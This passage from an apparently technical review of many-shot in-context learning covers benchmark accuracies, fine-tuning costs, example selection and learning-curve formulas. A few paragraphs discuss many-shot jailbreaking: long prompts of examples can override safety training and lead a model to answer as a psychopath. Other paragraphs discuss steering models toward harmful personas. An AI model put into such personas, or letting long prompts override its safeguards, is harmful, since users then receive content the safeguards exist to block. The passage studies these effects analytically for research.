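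These curves come from a single run per prompt size, so small differences in them mean little. But they suggest that examples help strong models more by showing which answers are allowed than by showing how to tell requests apart. A developer could list the allowed answers directly, and the names of 151 intents take far fewer tokens than 1,000 examples.

A two-label task can also look as if it needs hundreds of examples when the model doesn't give one of the permitted answers. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B credit only for an exact match with the right answer. The model scored 20% without examples, 54% with eight and 78% with 256. Guessing would get about half of the cases right, so the 20% score means that the model mostly wrote something other than the two permitted answers.

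Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested QNLI and two similar datasets in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, but compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels. Their five small open-weight models did at least as well with a few representative examples as with larger sets. The two studies' results are consistent if many of Ou and colleagues' 256 examples helped by showing the form of the answer.

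### Fine-tuning on the same examples

A developer with 1,000 labelled examples could also fine-tune a model on them. Bertsch and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on Llama 2, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The fine-tuned models chose directly among the labels, so they could not give an invalid answer either.

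With few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA. On most datasets, LoRA did not beat long prompts even when trained on more examples than the prompts contained. Full fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in the context window. Datasets with many labels were the hardest for fine-tuning, probably because a classifier needs enough examples of each label. On Clinic-150, with 151 labels, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples.

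Bertsch and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model after each of 30 passes through the data and kept the version with the highest test accuracy, which gave fine-tuning an advantage that the prompted models did not have. However, they did not tune the training settings for each dataset, and they left out methods designed for fine-tuning on small amounts of data.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) defines *L*_A(*N*) as the expected loss with *N* examples in the prompt and *L*_B(*n*) as the expected loss after fine-tuning on *n* examples. Fine-tuning is better exactly when *L*_B(*n*) < *L*_A(*N*). The two curves can cross, so an average over all sizes does not show which method is better at a particular size. The context window limits *N* but not *n*, so fine-tuning can have lower loss with enough data even if it learns less from each example.

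A fine-tuned model is much cheaper to run than a many-shot prompt. It reads only the question, while 1,000 Banking-77 examples add about 27,400 tokens to every prompt. At Claude Fable 5.2's price for cached input, those tokens cost about half a cent per question, or roughly $5,500 per million. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when running costs matter most. Fine-tuning has less of an advantage for a company with many small tasks, since each would need its own fine-tuned model.

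### LongICLBench and the choice of a fair test

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported less favourable results in *LongICLBench*, a benchmark of six classification datasets with 28 to 174 labels. They gave 15 models between one and five examples of each label. Of the six datasets, only Banking-77 also appears in Bertsch and colleagues' study, and some of the models had the following accuracies on it:

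| Model | 77 examples | 154 | 231 | 308 | 385 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.5% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 79.8% | 81.2% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.0% | 62.6% | 62.2% | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.8% | 79.4% | 82.2% | 81.8% | 70.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, 32,000-token window | 30.2% | 70.4% | 72.0% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

The longest of these prompts had about 14,000 tokens, so the models that got worse were nowhere near the end of their context windows.

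Other datasets were harder. TacRED asks which of 41 relations holds between two things mentioned in a sentence. As the prompt went from one example per label to five, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 74.4 to 84.2, but Mistral 7B's fell from 53.3 to 42.3. Discovery asks which of 174 connecting words or phrases belongs between two sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 14% right with one example per label and 2.8% with five. GPT-4 Turbo got about 0.5%, no better than guessing. A fine-tuned model can reach 87%, so the task is learnable, although the dataset has at least 10,000 training examples of each connective.

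Li and colleagues argue that tasks like these test the use of long contexts better than the usual ones do. A model can find a planted sentence, or answer a question about a document, by using one short passage. To classify among 174 labels, it has to use the whole prompt, because otherwise it would miss some of the labels.

Bertsch and colleagues disagree about which tasks can show the effect of prompt length. They left out tasks on which models score near zero however many examples they get, and tasks on which adding examples lowers accuracy even in short prompts. They found that accuracy fell between one and ten examples on TacRED, and between five and ten on Discovery. They accept that these failures are important but do not think long prompts cause them.

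This reply answers the question of cause well, since prompt length does not explain why a model fails with only ten examples. But it also means that the average gain of 36.8 points comes from tasks on which many-shot prompting was likely to work, so a developer with a new task cannot assume a similar gain. Bertsch and colleagues also write that both studies found the same upward trend on Banking-77, which is true of Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo but not of GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus.

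Invalid answers may account for part of the disagreement. Several small models in *LongICLBench* got none of the 500 Banking-77 questions right, while random guessing among the labels would have got about six or seven right. The models were almost certainly writing something other than a permitted label, which constrained decoding would have prevented. This is a failure for anyone who wants to use the model, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could tell the requests apart.

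These datasets are also difficult to use as evidence of learning, because a label like "lost or stolen card" describes its own meaning, and a model can often apply it correctly without having seen any examples. *Learning how to Forget* (2026), a paper on more efficient forms of attention, replaces the labels in TREC, NLU, Banking-77 and Clinic-150 with numbers. A model then has to learn what each number means from the demonstrations, as with the marks A and B in the warehouse example, which makes this a stricter test of task learning than either of the earlier studies.

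### Many-shot prompting with images

An image takes up many tokens, so long context windows made an even bigger difference to prompts with images. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 14 datasets, with up to about 2,000 examples. The tasks included recognising skin diseases, land use in satellite images and breeds of pet. On ten classification datasets, each model scored an average of 17 points higher with the best number of examples for each dataset than with none. Jiang and colleagues picked that number after seeing the test results, so the average somewhat overstates what a user would gain.

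Each tenfold increase in the number of examples typically added about the same number of points to Gemini's accuracy. On a satellite dataset with ten kinds of land use, its accuracy rose from 36% to 74%, or about 21 points per tenfold increase. GPT-4o was less predictable, and on many datasets its accuracy dropped sharply before it rose. On pet breeds, its best prompt gained 11 points, yet the trend line that Jiang and colleagues fitted to its results sloped downwards. Neither model learned much about whether a drug binds to its target, a two-way choice on which their best accuracies were 55% and 55.5%.

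Two open-weight models, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, gained nothing from the examples, but some newer open models do benefit. *QCalEval* (2026) tested 17 models on plots from the calibration of quantum computers, with at most five examples. The score of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B rose from 49.2 to 81.5, nearly matching that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rose from 44.4 to 84.7. But all five Qwen3.5 models scored highest with one example and declined with more, and the largest of them, with 397 billion weights, had the lowest peak score. Larger or newer models therefore don't always benefit from more examples.

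### Measurements of 2025 and 2026

*Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the Banking-77 curve to 5,390 examples, enough to fill a 128,000-token window. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose steadily and then levelled off, at 80.8% with 3,850 examples and 82.3% with 5,390. Shuffling the examples changed the results by 2 to 3 points, which is more than the 1.5-point gain, so the last 1,540 examples may have added nothing. Llama 3.3 70B did better with small and medium prompts, but the 8B model caught up as prompts grew, and the 70B model got worse at the maximum length.

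Upasani and colleagues hypothesize that once a prompt has enough examples to identify the pattern, new ones mostly repeat information already in the prompt, and in very long prompts they compete with the useful ones for attention. They call their findings preliminary because the long curves come from one dataset.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the set-up. In Bertsch and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 reached 88% with fewer than 2,000 examples, while the newer Llama 3.1 8B reached only 35.9% with 5,390 in the other study. Neither model had instruction training. Constrained decoding probably explains much of the gap, so it is unsafe to compare accuracies across the two studies. The shapes of the curves are more comparable, and both flatten before the context window is full.

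On other tasks, Upasani and colleagues tried up to 32 examples with the 70B model. For extracting facts from web pages, accuracy rose from 74.2% without examples to 92.9% with four and 96.4% with 32. On a multiple-choice science test, it rose from 38.8% to 93.7% with four examples and then stayed flat. A model cannot learn much science from four questions, so the examples must mainly have shown it how to answer, which is task recognition.

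Accuracy can also level off after a model has learned from the examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic so that the ordinary rules, which models learn in training, give the right answer to only about 20% of the questions. In tests with up to 512 examples, GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 and then levelled off, so it must have learned the new rules from the prompt. The smallest models, including Qwen2.5 1.5B, did not improve.

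Tables of numbers are harder for general-purpose models. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MachineLearningLM* by removing the column names and asking models to predict each row's label from the numbers, so that knowledge from training would be of little help. They note that language models often stop improving on such tasks after a handful of examples. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B further on about 3 million artificial tables, each generated by a different random process, with up to 1,024 examples per prompt. This is similar to what Garg and colleagues did with linear functions, but it starts from a model already trained on language.

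After this training, accuracy on real tables from finance, biology and other fields kept rising as the number of examples grew from 8 to 1,024. With many examples, the model beat GPT-5-mini by about 15% on average. It came within about 2% of random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and clearly beat a method that copies the labels of the nearest examples. A 7-billion-weight transformer can therefore keep learning from hundreds of examples if its training has included enough tasks that require it. When general-purpose models stop improving early on tables, the cause is more likely their training than a limit of the architecture.

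Extra examples sometimes reduce accuracy, even on easy tasks. In Ou and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on QNLI fell from 78% with 256 examples to 67% with 1,024. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the same model kept improving slightly, from 49% to 55%. The best number of examples depends on the model and the task, so a developer has to find it by trying several.

### Choosing the examples

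Adding examples raises accuracy much less when software picks them to suit each question than when they are chosen at random. Bertsch and colleagues used BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question. On Banking-77, BM25 beat random selection by 51.5 points with a single example but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. A single random example has the right label about once in 77 times, whereas the closest match among 10,000 training examples often has it. A random set of 1,500 is large enough to contain good matches for most questions.

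Retrieval can provide much of the benefit of a long context window. With examples retrieved by BM25, the original 4,000-token Llama 2 reached 93.2% on Banking-77, while the 80,000-token version peaked at 88.1% with random examples. This suggests that the model does not need thousands of examples to learn the boundaries between labels. Retrieval was less effective for summarization, where it sometimes did worse than random selection.

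In Bertsch and colleagues' experiments, retrieved examples kept a small advantage over random ones in long prompts, but Upasani and colleagues found that they could do worse. When prompts contained the most similar examples of each label, accuracy fell from 83.4% with one example per label to 67.4% with 70. Random examples gave 82.3% at 70 per label. Upasani and colleagues attribute the fall with similar examples to redundancy. That explanation seems incomplete, because 70 per label comes to 5,390 examples, about half of the dataset, so the similar and random prompts must have shared many examples. The order of the examples may also have contributed.

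Retrieval gives every question a different prompt, which rules out caching. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for one set of examples to use for all questions. Its method uses a small model to compute the direction in which each training example would push that model during training, then picks the set whose average direction is closest to that of the full training data. With 4 to 128 examples, these sets beat random ones by about 4% on two models with around 70 billion weights and by about 2% on five commercial models. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines retrieval with caching. On Gemini models, its method matched or beat the best other selection method at as little as a tenth of the cost.

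A developer can also replace most of the examples with a short written guide to the task. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4.1 write such a guide from 100 or 150 worked examples. They tested it on eight reasoning tasks, chosen because many examples had improved accuracy on them. Average accuracy was 87.1% with eight examples, 91.0% with the full set and 90.0% with the guide and two examples, while the guide cut the prompt from about 42,000 tokens to 2,000. The guide preserved most of the gain from the full set, which suggests that the gain did not come only from finding a similar example for each question.

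The guide did worst on a task that asks what a pronoun refers to, where the right answer is sometimes "ambiguous". GPT-4.1 had included advice to use common sense, which led it to choose a referent even when the pronoun was ambiguous. When Honda and colleagues replaced that advice with an instruction to ignore world knowledge, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%.

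## Formulas that describe the learning curve

Researchers have described many-shot learning curves with a power law, a law derived from Bayes' theorem, and a model of belief that combines the two. Each fits many measured curves closely, but several formulas often fit the same curve about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence about what the language model does with the examples.

### The power law

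Accuracy can hide a lot of learning. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, its accuracy stays at zero. The negative log-likelihood of the answer, called the loss below, falls from 13.8 to 6.9. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), measured this loss as they added examples to the prompt. They found that its average over many questions follows

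average loss = *C*·*n*^(−*α*) + *K*

where *n* is the number of examples. *K* is the floor that the loss approaches as *n* grows. The intercept *C* is how far the loss is above the floor with one example, and the exponent *α* sets how fast it falls.

Anil and colleagues mainly studied unwanted behaviour, such as answering personality questions as a psychopath would. They also tested the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 on six ordinary question-answering datasets, covering trivia, common sense and logical reasoning, and the same formula fitted the results. They take this as some evidence that the unwanted behaviour comes from the same mechanisms as other in-context learning.

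Suppose *K* = 0, *C* = 8 and *α* = 0.5. The last column of the table is e^(−loss), the probability that corresponds to each loss.

| Examples | Loss | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Every fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the loss. To find how many examples a given loss *L* requires, solve the formula for *n*:

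*n* = (*C*/*L*)^(1/*α*)

Doubling *C* multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/0.5) = 4, so the loss reaches 1 at 256 examples instead of 64. Halving *α* instead squares the number, so the loss reaches 1 at 4,096 examples and 0.5 at 65,536. A change in the intercept therefore delays learning by a constant factor, while a change in the exponent has a larger effect the further the loss has to fall. This difference matters for judging whether safety training can withstand long prompts.

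Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents on many tasks, so they learned faster from the prompt. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, however, Anil and colleagues fitted a formula in which size changes only the floor. The formula matched results well on a test of common misconceptions and a set of school mathematics problems, but failed on the psychopathy questions.

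### Predicting beyond the measured range

Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

log(loss − *K*) = log *C* − *α* log *n*

This is a straight line with slope −*α* when both axes are logarithmic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, cautions that such laws are local empirical models, because the slope can differ between ranges.

The floor is hard to estimate from short prompts. The curve in the table and a second one with *K* = 1, *C* = 7 and *α* = 0.70 both have a loss of 8 with one example and 2 with 16, and between these points they never differ by more than 9%. At 256 examples, the first gives a loss of 0.5 and the second 1.14. An experimenter with noisy measurements up to 16 examples could easily pick the wrong curve.

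The power law also fails when there are no examples, since *n*^(−*α*) is infinite at *n* = 0, while a real model still gives the answer some probability. Anil and colleagues therefore suggest a bounded power law, *C*(1 + *n*/*n*_c)^(−*α*) + *K*. It starts at *C* + *K* and stays nearly flat until *n* is comparable to the constant *n*_c. It fitted the psychopathy questions well even for small *n*, although the extra constant would improve any formula's fit.

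### Where a power law could come from

Attention can produce a power law by averaging over examples. In a toy model that Anil and colleagues analyse, early layers condense each example into a vector, one attention unit averages these vectors, and later layers use the average to answer the question. The average over *n* random examples typically differs from the average over all possible examples by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*. Small deviations in opposite directions have opposite effects on the answer's probability, so these effects cancel in expectation. The remaining effect is proportional to the squared deviation, so the gap between the expected probability and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, a power law with *α* = 1.

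This explains why a power law might appear, but not why the measured exponent varies with model size. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) argue that the toy model must miss the true mechanism, because formulas that level off at both ends fit real models better. This objection is too strong, because the averaging argument applies only to large *n*. Anil and colleagues describe a second mechanism, in which the first token of the prompt receives a share of attention equal to *c*/(*n* + *c*) for some constant *c*. That share is finite at *n* = 0 and has the form of a bounded power law with *α* = 1.

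The average error over many questions can also follow a power law when the error on no single question does. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proved this for repeated attempts at a problem, but the mathematics applies more widely. Suppose the error on each question after *n* examples is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* differs between questions. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average error is the integral of (1 − *p*)^*n* over that range, which is 1/(*n* + 1). For large *n*, this is approximately 1/*n*, a power law with exponent 1, even though the error on every question falls exponentially. The few questions with *p* near zero improve so slowly that they eventually account for most of the average error.

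Even pure lookup can produce a power law. Suppose a model classifies a request correctly exactly when the prompt contains an example with the right label. With 77 equally common labels, its error after *n* examples would be (76/77)^*n*, which falls exponentially. If label frequencies were instead proportional to 1/rank², the error would fall roughly as 1/√*n* as long as some rare labels were still missing from the prompt. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the general result that frequencies proportional to 1/rank^(1+*β*) lead to an exponent of *β*/(1 + *β*). The same formula had appeared independently in research on debugging and repair work and in the theory of language models. An exponent of 0.5 is therefore compatible with a model that only copies labels.

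### A law from Bayes' theorem

Arora and colleagues derive the shape of the curve by assuming that the model does task recognition with a fixed set of tasks, much like the ideal predictor in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues.

Before any examples, the model gives task *m* a prior probability *ρ*ₘ. Let *P*ₘ be the probability of one of the examples if task *m* is the right one. The derivation treats all examples as identical and independent, so *n* of them have probability *P*ₘⁿ under task *m*. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of the task is then

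*p*(task *m* | *n* examples) = *ρ*ₘ*P*ₘⁿ / Σ *ρ*ⱼ*P*ⱼⁿ

To predict the next example, the model averages the probabilities *P*ₘ, weighting each task by its posterior:

*p*(next example) = Σ *ρ*ₘ*P*ₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σ *ρ*ₘ*P*ₘⁿ

It is often enough to distinguish the demonstrated task, with prior *ρ*⁺ and example probability *P*⁺, from everything else, with *ρ*⁻ and *P*⁻. Arora and colleagues also add an efficiency coefficient *κ*, because a long or informative example may count for more than a short one. (They write it as *K*, but it has nothing to do with the floor of the power law.) The law becomes

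*p*(next example) = [*ρ*⁺(*P*⁺)^(*κn*+1) + *ρ*⁻(*P*⁻)^(*κn*+1)] / [*ρ*⁺(*P*⁺)^(*κn*) + *ρ*⁻(*P*⁻)^(*κn*)]

The posterior odds are easier to work with:

posterior odds = (*ρ*⁺/*ρ*⁻) × (*P*⁺/*P*⁻)^(*κn*)

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, *κ* is 1, and each example has probability 0.9 under the demonstrated task and 0.3 otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so each example triples the odds.

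| Examples | Odds for the demonstrated task | Posterior probability of the task | Probability of the next example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 27 to 1,000 | 2.6% | 32% |
| 6 | 729 to 1,000 | 42% | 55% |
| 9 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 87% |
| 12 | 531 to 1 | 99.8% | 90% |

The odds are even when 3ⁿ = 1,000, after about 6.3 examples. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000, they are even after about 12.6. Making the task a thousand times less likely at the start only doubles the number of examples needed, because that number grows with the logarithm of the prior odds against the task. Halving *κ* also moves the halfway point from 6.3 to 12.6 examples, but the rise then takes twice as many examples, so the steepness of the curve can be used to distinguish a low prior from slow learning.

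Near the end of the curve, loss falls much faster under the Bayesian law than under the power law. In this case, each further example under the Bayesian law cuts the remaining uncertainty about the task to a third, while under a power law with *α* = 0.5, halving the remaining loss takes four times as many examples.

A power law can still be consistent with Bayesian learning. The exponential approach arises when the learner chooses among a few separate tasks. A Bayesian learner that estimates a continuous quantity improves more slowly. If it starts with no idea how biased a coin is, its average excess loss after *n* flips is about 1/(2*n*), a power law with *α* = 1. Ridge regression, the Bayesian method for learning a random linear function from noisy data, also has an excess error that falls roughly as 1/*n*. Comparing Arora and colleagues' law with a power law therefore tests only one particular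 Bayesian model.

### Fits to synthetic data and real models

Arora and colleagues first tested the laws on models they had trained themselves. The training text came in equal parts from five hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between hidden states and emit symbols. Each prompt listed short sequences from one of these processes, and the transformer had to predict the last symbol of each sequence. Transformers with one or two layers did not learn in context, so the averages cover only those with 3 to 16 layers.

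They compared the Bayesian law with the power law, the bounded power law and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped in the logarithm of *n*. They measured error as the root-mean-square difference between the law and the data, divided by the mean of the data. When they fitted whole curves, all four laws had errors between 0.0268 and 0.0279, and the Bayesian law did slightly worse than the others.

They then fitted each law to the beginning of a curve and used it to predict the rest. The table averages the prediction errors over transformers of five depths.

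| Part of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Logistic | Bounded power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.114 |
| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| First 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law extrapolated best from the first 5% of the curve, but with 10% the power law was slightly better. The Bayesian assumptions seem to help mainly when there is too little data to determine the curve. This advantage depended on simplifying the law. The full version for five tasks needs a separate probability for every pair of tasks, and most of these probabilities cannot be observed directly. Arora and colleagues gave many of the pairs the same value, which reduced the parameters from 31 to 16. Without this step, the error from the first 5% was 0.182, higher than for any of the other laws.

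The Bayesian law's fitted parameters made sense, which is better evidence for the law than how well it fits the data. The estimated priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should be for five equally common processes. The efficiency *κ* generally rose with the length of the examples, which makes sense because longer examples contain more information.

For pretrained language models, nobody knows the true priors, so this check is impossible. Arora and colleagues fitted the same laws to seven instruction-trained Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights, using six datasets that included factual statements, logic questions and personality tests. The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve's small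 advantage over the Bayesian law was.

The error depended far more on the dataset than on the law. For Llama 3.1 405B, all four laws had errors below 0.02 on each of the three personality tests, but about 0.35 on harmful requests. For Gemma 2B, the error on harmful requests was about 1.2 with every law, which is larger than the average probability being predicted. Because the laws were fitted to whole curves, these errors do not show that the Bayesian law extrapolates best on real models.

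Arora and colleagues say that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how the models behave, but because other laws fit equally well, they "do not claim to have proven that LLMs are Bayesian learners".

### A model of belief with diminishing evidence

In the Bayesian law, every example multiplies the odds by the same factor. In the formula from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), later examples count for less. The paper's prompts ask whether the model would make a given statement, and the examples show how someone with a particular personality, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, would answer. The right answer is "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so the model cannot succeed by always agreeing.

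They combine the examples with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards a behaviour. Their equation for the log odds that the model adopts the personality is

log odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

Here *N* is the number of examples and *m* is the strength of steering, which is zero for an ordinary prompt. The other letters are constants fitted to the data: *b* is the log of the prior odds, *a* is the effect of steering, *γ* is the strength of the evidence, and *α* sets how quickly extra examples lose value. The probability of an answer that fits the personality is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)).

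The exponent comes from the power law. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the *n*th example contributes an amount of evidence proportional to *n*^(−*α*), so the total grows roughly as *N*^(1−*α*). If every example carried equal evidence, the total would be proportional to *N*. Bayes' theorem does not require this discount; they include it to match the losses that Anil and colleagues measured.

With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, *b* is −6.9, and with a likelihood ratio of 3, *γ* is 1.1. If *α* = 0, the odds are even after 6.3 examples, as before. If *α* = 0.5, the evidence grows as √*N*, and the odds are even after about 40 examples. The probability of the personality's answer is then about 3% after 10 examples, 51% after 40 and 98% after 100, which gives an S-shaped curve when *N* is on a logarithmic scale. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000, reaching even odds takes about 158 examples, which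 is four times as many, compared with twice as many when *α* = 0.

Steering shifts the log odds by a constant, so in this model it has the same effect as a different prior. In the case with *α* = 0.5 and prior odds of 1 to 1,000, steering that multiplies the prior odds by ten reduces the halfway point from 40 examples to about 18. For the general case, setting the log odds to zero gives

*N** = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*)/*γ*]^(1/(1−*α*))

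Bigelow and colleagues tested this on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 examples. Across five personalities, the average correlation between predictions and held-out data was 0.98, and for the halfway point *N** it was 0.97. For the main predictions, the correlation was 0.98 with Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.97 with Gemma 2 9B and 0.98 with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, even though the 70B model adopted the personalities after far fewer examples. The predictions were also accurate with three possible answers instead of two, with a correlation of 0.96 in a test where the prompt swapped the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

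The test was easier than it might seem, although these correlations are impressive for a model with four constants. Bigelow and colleagues held out some steering strengths rather than longer prompts, so the result is little evidence about extrapolating from 10 examples to 1,000. They also picked datasets on which they expected nearly perfect performance within 128 examples, so most of the variation is between probabilities near zero and near one. Any S-shaped curve with the right halfway point would correlate strongly with such data. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the language model was already likely to show.

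When steering was too strong, answers moved towards chance regardless of the number of examples. In one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

### Other ways for evidence to count less

Examples could also lose value because the model gives less weight to older ones. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open-weight models a list of 100 coin flips. The chance of heads was 75% for the first 50 flips and 25% for the rest. They tracked the probability each model gave to heads as the list grew. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin with a fixed bias, which weights all flips equally, did not explain the results. A version that slightly reduces the weight of all earlier flips after each new one fitted much better, almost perfectly in some cases. Gupta and colleagues say they are not claiming that the models are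 explicitly Bayesian.

This kind of forgetting limits how much evidence can accumulate. If the weight of every earlier flip shrinks by 10% at each step, the total never exceeds the weight of ten new flips, however long the prompt is. With the discount in Bigelow and colleagues' belief model, the total evidence keeps growing as the prompt gets longer.

Forgetting weakens the prior as well as the evidence from earlier examples. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) models it by raising the current posterior to a power below one before each update. With a power of 0.9, prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become even between the fourth and fifth examples, whereas ordinary updating needs 6.3. The belief model with *α* = 0.5 also makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, but it does not weaken the prior, so it needs 40 examples.

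### Why a good fit does not identify the mechanism

All these formulas describe a smooth improvement that eventually slows or levels off. Each has three or four adjustable constants, so it can approximate the others over a limited range. Averaging makes them even harder to tell apart. Bigelow and colleagues note that they fitted their model to averages over many random prompts. If the language model switched abruptly in each prompt, but after a different number of examples each time, the average would still be a smooth S-shaped curve.

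Researchers have explained one well-known learning curve in two different ways. In a 2025 experiment, researchers placed 16 unrelated words on a grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long random walk between neighbouring words. As the walk grew longer, the model became much better at naming a valid next word, and its internal vectors for the words came to resemble the grid. The researchers took this as evidence that the model had inferred the grid's structure. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) attributes the performance to a simple copying rule, in which the model predicts word B after word A if B followed A earlier. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so copying gives valid answers without knowledge of the grid. Disabling the attention units that carry out this rule made performance substantially worse.

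Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, fitted a version of the belief model to the same task, but mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring. The fitted prior was lower for the grid, which takes more information to describe. They argue that pure copying would not produce this difference. They also added a vector that pointed from "ring" to "grid" to the model's internal activations. This moved its predictions towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. They conclude that the model both infers the structure and copies. They needed the interventions to support this, because the accuracy curve alone fits either explanation.

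With positive constants, all of these formulas predict that more examples of the same task will always help, but some learning curves get worse over part of their range. Dong and colleagues found that the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on tables of numbers was lower with 512 examples than with 64, and only about 1.8% better than with eight. Arora and colleagues left out the last 10% of each context window because many models got worse there. A developer who fits a formula to results from short prompts can therefore estimate how much additional examples might help, but can't use it to predict when they will start to do harm.

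## Whether the model looks up similar examples or combines them all

When language models classify short texts, most of the benefit of a long prompt comes from the examples that most resemble the text being classified. Similarity matters less on tasks that have a hidden rule or need a worked solution, but models also gain less from long prompts on these tasks, and there is little evidence that they combine hundreds of examples.

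### Two tasks that need different methods

Suppose a customer's message in Banking-77 is "I think I left my card in a taxi", and the prompt contains "Someone took my wallet with my card in it" with the label "lost or stolen card". Lookup is enough here, because the model can copy that label and ignore the hundreds of other examples.

Now suppose a hidden rule turns one number into another, and the prompt lists these pairs:

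3 → 9, 5 → 25, 6 → 36, 9 → 50, 12 → 50

The rule is to square the number and cap the result at 50. No single pair is enough to identify it, since the first pair also fits "multiply by three" and "add six", and a model can only find the cap by comparing the last two pairs with the others. For the input 7, copying the nearest example's output gives 36. To get the correct answer, 49, the model has to combine the examples.

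A model could also do something in between, such as finding the twenty most similar examples and choosing the most common answer among them. Attention is well suited to this because it averages over many positions. Experiments therefore have to establish how many examples affect an answer, and whether the model's interpretation of each example depends on the others.

### Restricting attention between examples

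Bertsch and colleagues suspected that long prompts help mainly by giving the model more examples to look up. To test this, they restricted attention in the 32,000-token version of Llama 2. They divided the examples into blocks of equal size and let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block of the prompt. The new message could still attend to every example.

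The first block had to stay visible because models work badly without access to the start of the prompt. Attention weights must sum to one, so models learn to put surplus attention there, which researchers call an attention sink.

With blocks of 50 examples, the model reached 95% of its normal accuracy on Banking-77, and it needed blocks of similar size to do so on the other datasets. With fewer than ten examples per block, accuracy was close to zero. Bertsch and colleagues then held the block size fixed and added blocks. This raised accuracy greatly once blocks had about ten examples, even though each example still had only a few neighbours to attend to.

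These results favour lookup. Accuracy depended mainly on how many examples the new message could attend to, and cutting most of the links between examples did not hurt it badly. It should have if the model worked out the boundaries between labels by comparing examples from all over the prompt.

However, with blocks of 50, an example can still attend to as many as 199 others, counting those in earlier blocks. If all 77 labels were equally common, 199 random examples would include any given label 93% of the time, so the model could still compare most labels with one another.

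The experiment also lets the model combine examples when it processes the new message. One step of gradient descent, as in the small regression models, combines all the examples without any attention between them. Block attention would not disrupt a model that worked this way, so the test rules out long-range comparison among the examples, but the model could still combine them at the last step.

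The failure with small blocks is harder to explain by lookup alone, because if each example were a self-contained record, the model should be able to use it without its neighbours. Bertsch and colleagues think examples encoded with too little context are uninformative. The model also wasn't trained with attention broken up this way, which could have contributed to the failure.

### A lookup mechanism inside small language models

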